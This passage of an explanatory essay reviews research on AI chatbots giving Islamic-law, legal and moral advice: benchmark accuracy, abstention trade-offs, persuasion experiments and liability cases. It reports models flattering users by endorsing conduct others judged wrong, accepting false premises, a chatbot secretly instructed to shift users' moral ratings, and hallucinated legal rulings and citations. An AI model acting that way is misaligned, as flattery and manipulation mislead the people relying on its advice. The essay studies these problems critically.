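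The results for individual question types are more useful. GPT-5 was fully correct 78 percent of the time when asked to explain the reason behind a rule, but 47 percent of the time when asked to list the conditions a rule imposes. About a third of its lists were only partly right. Elmahjub and colleagues think a model can explain a rule from a general grasp of legal principles but needs the exact text to list its conditions. Marking may explain some of the gap, since graders can check a list more strictly than an explanation. Either way, a user could get a persuasive account of why a contract is valid that leaves out the condition her contract fails to meet.

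### One question, four schools

The right answer to a question of Islamic law can depend on the school. Shafi'is and Hanbalis hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, while Hanafis and Malikis do not. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiqhQA, a benchmark built around such differences. It has 120 questions on worship, marriage and divorce, each with an answer for all four Sunni schools in Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs.

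GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, did best of the six models. In English it was fully correct on 46 percent of the questions, with 56 percent for the Hanafi school, 49 for the Hanbali, 41 for the Shafi'i and 37 for the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect that it did best on the Hanafi school because the web holds more Hanafi material. In Arabic, the language of the encyclopedia from which they took the rulings, GPT-4o was fully correct on only 28 percent, with little difference between schools.

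Most of the drop came from answers that moved from fully to partly correct. The share of completely wrong answers rose only from 17 to 19 percent, so the result does not mean that the system misled Arabic speakers 72 percent of the time. An answer could also lose marks for adding relevant information beyond what was asked, so the Prophet's reply to the sailor who asked about seawater might have counted as only partly correct.

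GPT-4o turned the encyclopedia's rulings into questions and answers for this test, took the test, and marked it. People checked the questions and a tenth of the marking, but Abdelaal and colleagues still object that the evaluation may be circular. A milder form of this objection could be made to their own law questions, because OpenAI models extracted the rulings and wrote the questions. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo approved 207 of the 213 questions in a sample.

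In a much smaller comparison with official fatwas on yoga, GPT-4o got 6 of 14 right. With so few answers, its true accuracy could be from about 20 to 70 percent.

Most people who ask a chatbot about Islamic law do not name a school. Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 questions in which each option was the correct answer of a different school, and recorded each model's choices. Gemini 3 Flash spread its choices almost evenly, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 percent of the time. The researchers report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's figure if the test included all 800 questions.

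An even spread of answers across schools is fair to the schools but not obviously good for the user. Someone who asks about guardians one day and witnesses the next could get answers from two different schools, combine them, and unintentionally enter an invalid marriage.

### American law

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam. It did much worse at legal research. In a test by Magesh and colleagues, which Elmahjub and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 answered 49 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 43 percent. Dahl and colleagues had earlier put about 200,000 questions to GPT-4 and three other models of the time, without letting them search. The models hallucinated on at least 75 percent of the questions about what a court had decided.

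Magesh and colleagues also tested commercial tools that search legal databases before they answer. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65 percent of the questions and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42 percent, a lower share than GPT-4 got right, and hallucinated on 33 percent. Its other answers were incomplete, which is usually less harmful than a hallucination because a lawyer can see that something is missing.

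These figures describe models several generations old, so nobody should quote them as the error rate of a current chatbot. They do show that a model can pass a professional exam and still be unreliable on case law. The results for the search tools also suggest that access to the right sources reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it.

### False premises and second attempts

People often ask questions that contain a mistake. Elmahjub and colleagues asked models to list Abu Hanifa's eight conditions for *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now and the seller delivers later. Abu Hanifa set six conditions. Llama 4 Maverick, another Meta model, listed eight, partly by splitting and repeating the real ones.

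The benchmark has 51 questions with a false premise. When the prompt included worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the false premise in four questions, GPT-5 in nine and Grok-4 in thirteen. The other five models each did so in more than 40 percent of the questions (the paper's abstract says six models did). GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, accepted the most, with 44.

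Lack of knowledge probably explains much of why models accept false premises, though the behavior looks like sycophancy. Models with lower overall scores accepted far more false premises, and without the correct number of conditions Abu Hanifa set, a model has no basis for correcting a user who gets it wrong. The worked examples slightly raised average acceptance, from 37 to 41 percent, and raised Grok-4's from 6 to 13 percent, perhaps because they led the models to answer every question directly.

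Forty-five of the 51 false premises concern the author, school or date of a law book, details that few laypeople would mention. A user is more likely to be wrong about her own affairs, such as by calling a loan interest-free when the contract includes interest disguised as a fee. A model might be good at correcting the date of a book and still accept her description of the loan.

Answers also change when the law and the facts stay the same. GPT-4o's results depended on whether the question was in English or Arabic, and Broyde got a different conclusion from GPT-4 by asking for a longer answer.

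A questioner can also argue with a chatbot, which was not possible with the fatwa websites that Turks used before. In Turkey, Google searches for "caiz mi" ("is it permitted?") rose from the mid-2000s and have declined in the 2020s. Koru (2026), in *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?*, guesses that people are taking these questions to chatbots instead. He tried to argue two chatbots out of the official answer, but one person's attempts cannot show how often persistence works. The benchmarks for Islamic law do not show it either, because they mark only the first answer.

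### When it is better to decline

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if it declines the questions it would get wrong. Whether it should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a right answer is worth *b* to the questioner, a wrong answer costs her *h*, and declining is worth 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, an answer is worth on average

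*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

This is more than 0 only if

*p* > *h*/(*h* + *b*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75 percent, and if it does nine times as much, to 90 percent. So the same model, with the same knowledge, should answer a question about the wording of a greeting but decline one about whether a divorce has taken effect, where a mistake does more harm.

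Atif and colleagues tested abstention by telling models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, or they would go to jail. A stricter version of the prompt added that the user would be imprisoned and fined as well. Under the milder prompt in Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 percent of the questions, got about 9 percent right and 1 percent wrong. GPT-4o, under the stricter prompt in Arabic, declined 38 percent and got 30 percent wrong, which leaves 32 percent right. The last two columns apply the formula to 100 questions:

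| Model, language and prompt | Declined | Right | Wrong | Net value if *h* = *b* | Net value if *h* = 3*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic, milder | 90 | 9 | 1 | +8*b* | +6*b* |
| GPT-4o, Arabic, stricter | 38 | 32 | 30 | +2*b* | −58*b* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English, milder | 20 | 45 | 40 | +5*b* | −75*b* |

In Arabic, GPT-4o gave more than three times as many right answers as Gemini, but only 52 percent of the answers it gave were right. That accuracy is barely high enough if mistakes do little harm and far too low if they do a lot. GPT-4o would be the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about 0.8*b*.

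Gemini was not consistently cautious. In English, as the third row shows, it declined far less often and was wrong nearly as often as it was right. (The published figures for this row are approximate and add up to slightly more than 100.) The warnings had an even stranger effect on Fanar, a model from Qatar, which in English declined 25 percent of the questions under the milder prompt and only 4 percent under the stricter one. If these models had been declining because they could detect the limits of their knowledge, a change of language or a stricter warning should not have had such effects.

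The sample also had only 48 questions in each language. Gemini answered about five of the Arabic ones, so the reported 1 percent wrong would be about half a question. If it got four right and one wrong, its net value at *h* = 3*b* is about +2*b* per 100 questions, and one more mistake would have made it negative. The comparison with GPT-4o also mixes results from two prompts, although Gemini declined 90 percent of the Arabic questions under both. GPT-4o's large loss at *h* = 3*b* is more reliable because changing a few answers would not have reversed it.

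Newer models seldom decline to answer unless told to. In the tests by Elmahjub and colleagues, GPT-5 declined 0.09 percent of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most often, at 3.66 percent. Claude declined mostly on one hard type of question, which asked whether an author cites another jurist on some point and, if so, whom. GPT-5 got 47 percent of these right and hallucinated on 41 percent. Claude declined about a quarter of them, got 35 percent right and hallucinated on 24 percent. If a right answer earns one point and a hallucination loses one, Claude scores 11 per 100 questions and GPT-5 scores 6, even though Claude got fewer right.

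The same calculation gives different results for different legal research tools. If an accurate answer is worth *b*, a hallucination does 3*b* of harm, and an incomplete answer is worth nothing, the net value per 100 questions is 14*b* for Lexis+ AI, −57*b* for Westlaw's tool, and −80*b* for GPT-4.

To follow the rule, a model would have to estimate its own chance of being right. Gaben and colleagues asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 percent, and all were overconfident. On open questions without a passage, GPT-5.1's average confidence was about 25 points higher than the average quality of its answers. It tended to be more confident about its better answers, with a correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. For Gemini 3 Pro the correlation was only 0.14, so although it gave better answers, its stated confidence was of very little use in identifying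 which ones to distrust. Developers could correct a constant exaggeration by subtracting 25 points, but they can't correct a number that hardly varies with the quality of the answer.

The formula also leaves out any harm from declining. Declining may not harm a questioner whom al-Nawawi would have excused, but it does harm a tenant with a court deadline tomorrow. If declining does her harm *d*, the model should answer when *p* is greater than (*h* − *d*)/(*h* + *b*). With *h* = 3*b* and *d* = *b*, the threshold falls from 75 percent to 50 percent. A model that declines 90 percent of the time would be a poor adviser for her, however few mistakes it made.

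### A book rule and a particular person

Nearly all these tests check whether a system can report what is written in legal texts. Atif and colleagues say they tested the schools' established positions and not fatwas, which depend more on the case. They add that in financial matters declining to answer is not enough, because a competent system would notice what the question leaves out and ask about it, but their benchmark gives no credit for doing so.

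Benchmark writers do this because a question needs one correct answer, or a small set of them, before anyone can mark it. When Gaben and colleagues reviewed their questions, they reworded 82 that were ambiguous, unclear in scope or dependent on unstated context. That made the test fairer, but it also removed the difficulty that al-Nawawi told muftis to look for. The Lahore office, for example, sent Peshawar the wrong rate of alms even though it could have passed an exam on both rates.

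The finance questions that Elbadry and colleagues collected are closer to real cases because people had sent them to muftis. But the model receives a tidied version of each question, can't ask the questioner anything, and is scored on whether it agrees with one mufti's answer, though another mufti might have answered differently. *FaithfulBench* (2026) instead measures whether AI counsel upholds or undermines the faith that the user professes, and a model could do badly on this even if it got every rule right.

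A low score on tests of written rules is a strong reason not to trust a model with someone's case, because a model cannot apply a rule it has not learned. A high score is weaker evidence that the model can be trusted, because it could correctly report how the Fiqh Academy classifies diabetic patients by risk and still tell a woman on insulin to fast without checking her risk category.

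## How does moral advice from AI affect the people who receive it?

People can act on a chatbot's answer even if it is wrong or nobody has authorised it. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early test of this. Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and some opposed it. The researchers then showed 1,851 Americans one answer each and asked them about a runaway tram that is about to kill five people. In one version, throwing a switch sends the tram down a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, pushing a large stranger off a bridge will stop the tram.

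Some readers learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others read that it came from "a moral advisor". In the bridge version, among those who knew it was from ChatGPT, 63 percent thought it right to push the stranger when the answer favoured the sacrifice, and 25 percent when it opposed it. For the supposed advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 percent. Yet 80 percent of all readers said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

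The experiment had no group that judged without advice, so it shows how far apart the two answers pushed people but not how far either one moved them. The results include only the 767 readers who could later say both what the advice was and where it came from. This exclusion probably removed many people who had ignored the advice, which would make its influence look larger.

### Reasons and persuasion

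A chatbot can argue for its verdict, which might explain why people follow it. To find out, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people the bridge dilemma with either a full answer or only its verdict. These are the percentages who thought it right to push the stranger:

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
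|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77 | 23 |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75 | 18 |
| "Moral advisor", verdict only | 78 | 19 |

Removing the reasons made no significant difference, although readers found the reasoned version more plausible. They also rated ChatGPT lower than the advisor as a moral authority (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6), but followed its advice about as often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma so unpleasant that they take any advice that ends it, then decide afterwards that the advice made sense. People facing a real decision may be just as glad to be given an answer, but participants paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey have less reason to think hard about the dilemma.

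Bad reasons may put people off moral advice more than missing reasons do. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. The two results are compatible if readers notice when an argument is bad but not when it is absent. In that case, requiring a chatbot to give reasons would help users reject some bad advice, but only if the reasons were visibly bad.

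Other limits on the influence of AI advice have little to do with trust in AI. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 participants in total, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. ChatGPT's advice had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both ChatGPT and the expert more, regardless of their attitudes toward AI.

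Those experiments used fixed texts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They then talked to a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings of four of the acts. It argued for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the lenient arguments and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the strict ones. Both changes remained two weeks later. Ratings of four other acts, which a second chatbot had discussed without moral argument, hardly changed.

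Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always argued in that direction, so in this design drift could look like persuasion. The comparison acts had an average rating near the middle, so upward and downward drift in them would have roughly cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would have been more convincing.

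### How people rate the advice

People often rate an AI's moral advice at least as highly as an expert's. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

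*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) also compared Appiah's advice with a model's, this time GPT-4's. In the pilot, readers who did not know the source chose the AI's advice 57 percent of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy among them chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of these experts made the direct comparison, too few to show a real preference.

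In the main experiment, with 642 people, those who saw only the dilemmas preferred a human expert to AI 72.6 percent of the time. Among people who read both answers, 53.2 percent preferred Appiah's when they knew the sources, and 46.3 percent did when they didn't. So reading the advice seems to overcome much of the initial reluctance about AI advice. But some of the drop may come from the first group being asked whom they would want advice from, while the others were asked which answer was more useful.

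High ratings are weak evidence that advice is good, because fluent writing can produce them. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of human writers on almost every measure. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human writers were undergraduates and attributes the AI's advantage to its style.

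Well-written advice can also depend on how the user words the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they more often recommended doing nothing. In a second study, with 490 participants, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". If one woman asks such a model whether she should tell her sister about an affair, and another asks whether she should keep it secret, the model may answer "no" to both, giving them opposite advice. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the biases toward inaction and toward "no" also appeared in everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit, while human participants showed neither.

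### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask about a quarrel usually describe it from their own side, so sycophancy is a particular danger in moral advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had voted that each poster was in the wrong. On average, the models still endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 percent of cases.

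Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured what such endorsement does. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take one line or the other. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows the average for endorsement minus the average for criticism:

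| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it. In participants' messages to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50 percent after endorsement. People trusted the human label more, but neither the label nor the tone significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to repair things.

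Participants also rated the endorsing replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. This gives a company that trains its models on users' ratings a commercial reason to keep the models agreeable. A mufti who depended on fees could face a similar temptation, which is one argument for the older preference that muftis work without charging fees.

All the figures in the table compare endorsement with criticism, so part of each gap may arise because criticism made people more contrite than they would have been without any advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,099 people, found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with a neutral AI did.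 Cheng and colleagues measured other outcomes and found that readers often took a "neutral" reply as quiet approval, so this result does not refute theirs. But it leaves open how much harm a sycophantic chatbot does compared with no chatbot.

### Repeated use and real decisions

Many people now take personal questions to chatbots. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20 percent of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Americans under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Twelve percent of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited in *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). These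 figures measure different things, and none isolates questions about what a person ought to do, so they cannot show how often people ask a chatbot for something like a ruling.

Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the first group said they had followed its advice, even though the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62 percent said they had followed the advice.

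The study relied on participants' own reports of what they did. Because 59.5 percent of the control group also reported following advice, the 16-point difference between the groups is more informative than the headline figure. In the long run, the advice did not make people happier than a chat about hobbies did.

Few experiments have studied repeated use. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans spend three weeks either discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or using none. By the end, the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction was about 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually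 call small. When 500 other people tried all three versions, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Afterwards, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the three groups, comfort with asking people fell. The groups differed in how far the chatbot personalised its replies, but all three groups used a chatbot, so the study cannot show that the conversations caused the fall.

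Decisions about money seem harder to influence than opinions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ran an experiment with 572 people, about a quarter of whom acted as advisers. The rest had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. On average, people chose to give £25.80 after discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after discussing it with a human adviser, and £30.40 with no discussion. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its data are compatible with AI advice reducing donations by as much as £10, or raising them by as much as £1, compared with no advice.

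The chatbot endorsed the donor's plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and donors found it far more trustworthy. But when advisers suggested a sum, the chatbot's average was £36.70, almost the same as the human average of £35.90. When asked directly how to divide the money, the model gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. It evidently accommodated the donor in conversation, which al-Nawawi's narrator was not supposed to do.

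### Warnings, questions and authority

Nobody had authorized any of these chatbots to issue rulings. The older institutions tried to make influence depend on authority. In the tram experiments, however, people followed ChatGPT's advice almost as often as the advisor's, even though they thought it had less moral authority. Declaring that chatbots are not muftis may therefore be correct but do little to reduce their influence.

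Companies and legislators have proposed warnings as a remedy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three warnings in a study of 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Each warning was a banner that stayed on the screen throughout. One said only that the chatbot was AI, another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

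The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and made people less likely to want to use it again, but did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The results do not rule out a small benefit. For the stronger warnings, the data were compatible with a reduction in feeling right of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth finding.

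These banners also differ from religious disclaimers such as ChatHPT's, which members who accept Muhammadiyah's authority have a reason to heed. A disclaimer that names a scholar might work even better, because it gives the user a specific person to consult. None of these experiments tested either kind of disclaimer.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could ask questions to help people think through a conflict instead of immediately endorsing their side, but they did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from a study of health advice, described by the Oxford Internet Institute, in which users often did not know which facts a model needed to advise them well. This finding supports al-Nawawi's practice of asking for the details.

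AI advice may also weaken the authority that human advisers hold. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Those patients found communication with their doctors less smooth and said they were less likely to follow medical advice. The study does not report whether they ended up better or worse off, and ignoring a doctor who prescribes too much could be sensible. Rabbis and imams may meet the same scepticism from people who have already consulted a chatbot, although patients' reluctance to follow medical advice is only indirect evidence of that.

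### What people may gain

If advice from AI can make people less willing to apologise, it can presumably make them more willing too. The experiments offer some support for this, since participants who received criticism were more conciliatory than those who received endorsement. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A chatbot could help a user mend a quarrel with a brother by describing how the brother might see it, and some people would accept this more easily from a machine than from a relative who had taken sides.

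AI also makes advice easier to get. A chatbot answers at midnight, usually costs little or nothing, and is available to people who live far from any rabbi or cannot pay a lawyer. The advice need not be poor either. Luettgau and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4o messages that their safety filter had flagged and judged that 0.09 percent of all the model's messages might have contained harmful advice. Their study covered single conversations with ordinary adults, not people in a crisis.

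Privacy matters most for questions that people are ashamed to ask. Someone whose imam knows the whole family may prefer to ask a machine, much as some women prefer a yoetzet (a female adviser on Jewish law) to a male rabbi. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which many young people found it easier to discuss their mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor. However, the company behind a chatbot can often store the conversation, while a priest is forbidden to repeat a confession.

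Whether someone gains from a chatbot's advice depends on whom they would otherwise have asked. A person with a good rabbi nearby may lose by asking a chatbot first, even if the same answer could help someone with nobody to ask. None of the experiments compared a chatbot with the participant's own priest, rabbi, lawyer or friend. The human advisers in the donation study were other paid participants, who wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation, compared with the chatbot's 525. Appiah answers letters in a newspaper and cannot question the writer. Most of the experiments relied on paid online participants in Britain or the United States, and on GPT-4o or older models.

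## Who is answerable today when an AI misstates someone's obligations?

In autumn 2023 New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to tell business owners which rules they had to follow. When reporters tested it the next year, it said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it also said landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers and businesses could refuse cash.

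Suppose a café owner kept a fifth of her staff's tips because of that answer. The owner could be held liable, as could a lawyer who had repeated the answer to her, the city that ran the chatbot, or the company that built the model. As of December 2026, courts have long experience with claims against people who break rules and lawyers who give bad advice. They have a little experience with claims against organisations that put a chatbot on their website, and almost none with claims against model developers.

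### The person who followed the answer

The café owner has to repay the tips, because a chatbot's mistake does not change what she owed her staff. She can argue only that she does not deserve a penalty on top of the repayment.

In a criminal case, the defence of relying on an official statement of the law would probably not help her, because the state labor department, not the city, enforces New York's rules on tips. A private chatbot has no official standing. Straight Arrow News' *ChatGPT told him he wouldn't face charges. Then came the arrest warrant* describes what happened to a man who consulted one.

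Tax penalties leave more room for argument, because they depend partly on how careful the taxpayer was. Americans can avoid some penalties by showing "reasonable cause" and good faith, and relying on a professional is a classic way to do so, according to the tax law firm Wood LLP. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court set three conditions: the adviser was a competent professional, the taxpayer supplied all the necessary facts, and the taxpayer relied on the advice in good faith. A chatbot user might well meet the last two conditions, but would find it hard to persuade a judge that the chatbot was a competent professional, even if it scored well on benchmarks.

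The Tax Court's decisions about tax software are the closest precedents. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), it refused to excuse a man who blamed his program, saying such software is only as good as the information the user enters. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), it excused a man who had made one isolated mistake while copying figures from an unfamiliar form. In both cases, the court considered how careful the user had been. Someone who asked a chatbot about a large deduction and checked nothing would be in a weak position, especially since the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has warned taxpayers not to rely solely on AI advice.

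Even relying on a human adviser does not always excuse someone who fails to meet an obligation. In the Upper Tribunal's *Hill and McCracken v HMRC* (2026), two British pension administrators had ignored notices from the tax authority because their adviser thought no reply was necessary. Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC* reports that the tribunal agreed with the lower tribunal that they had no reasonable excuse, but rejected its approach to the size of the penalties.

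No court appears to have decided yet whether following a chatbot's advice can itself excuse someone. The British case of Felicity Harber, which people sometimes cite, does not answer the question because she used AI to argue against a tax penalty, not to find out whether any tax was due. She appealed against the £3,265 penalty in 2023 and gave the tribunal nine invented precedents. Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal* reports that the judge accepted she did not know they were false.

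### Lawyers and judges who passed it on

If the café owner's lawyer had copied the chatbot's answer into a letter, the lawyer would be answerable for it. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand roughly what a tool can and cannot do, though they need not be experts, and must check its output as thoroughly as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that may learn from it, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. They may not bill for hours that the tool saved them. The opinion is only guidance, and each state enforces its own rules.

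Courts have been much more active about invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early and widely publicized case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, yet Advocate Magazine's *AI in the courts* reports that others kept making the same mistake and that penalties have been rising. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), where 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were false. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not working, removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. An Illinois bankruptcy judge sent a lawyer for AI training after he cited four cases that did not exist as he described them, according to PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school*.

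These sanctions catch the mistakes that are easiest to see, because anyone can look up a case and find that it does not exist. If a lawyer cites a real case but leaves out a condition that the client fails to meet, the other side may not notice. Advice given privately never reaches a judge. The fines also do not compensate the client, who has to sue for malpractice.

Judges make the same mistake with less at stake for themselves. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, apparently taken from a draft by the husband's lawyer. The appeals court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders in July 2025 and later told a senator that staff members had used AI to draft them. A party harmed by such an order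 cannot sue the judge and can only appeal or ask for a correction, which works if someone checks the citations before the time to appeal runs out.

### Companies that put a chatbot on their website

The best-known decision against a company concerns an airline fare. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after the trip, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

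In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small claims tribunal, heard a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, the statement must be false or misleading, the company must have been careless in making it, the customer must reasonably have relied on it, and the reliance must have caused a loss.

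Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

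This is a small claims decision, so it does not bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a disclaimer can protect a company. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but did not produce them, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. A company that produced a clear disclaimer might have done better.

A German court has since taken a similar view of who is responsible. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot told enquirers that the clinic's two managing doctors held specialist titles that they did not have. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making such statements, which protects future patients but does not compensate anyone. The judgment was not yet final when *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) described it in June.

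### Governments

Moffatt received the discount that the airline's chatbot had promised, but people whom the government misinforms usually don't get what they were promised. Kevin Kim, who ran New York City's small business department, brought up the airline's case on a panel about MyCity and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) shows that Kim was worried about losing the public's trust, but his remark is also close to the truth about American law.

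In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder with a disability pension asked navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an out-of-date rule. He earned too much and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court refused to restore them, because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. If wrong advice could entitle someone to payment, any official could change the law by misstating it. The same reasoning applies when a computer program makes the misstatement.

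Programs that answer people's legal questions are common. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) reports on a survey of all federal agencies and interviews with officials in charge of the most developed tools, which use answers that staff have written and approved in advance. The tools often present complicated or unsettled law as if it were simple, a problem the paper calls "simplexity". Officials said that they kept answers short because people do not read long ones. All agreed that users could not legally rely on the tools, and none knew of a public archive that a user could use to prove what a tool had told her the year before. Some agencies also judged a tool partly by how rarely it replied "I don't know", the answer that the jurist Malik gave to most of the questions in one famous report.

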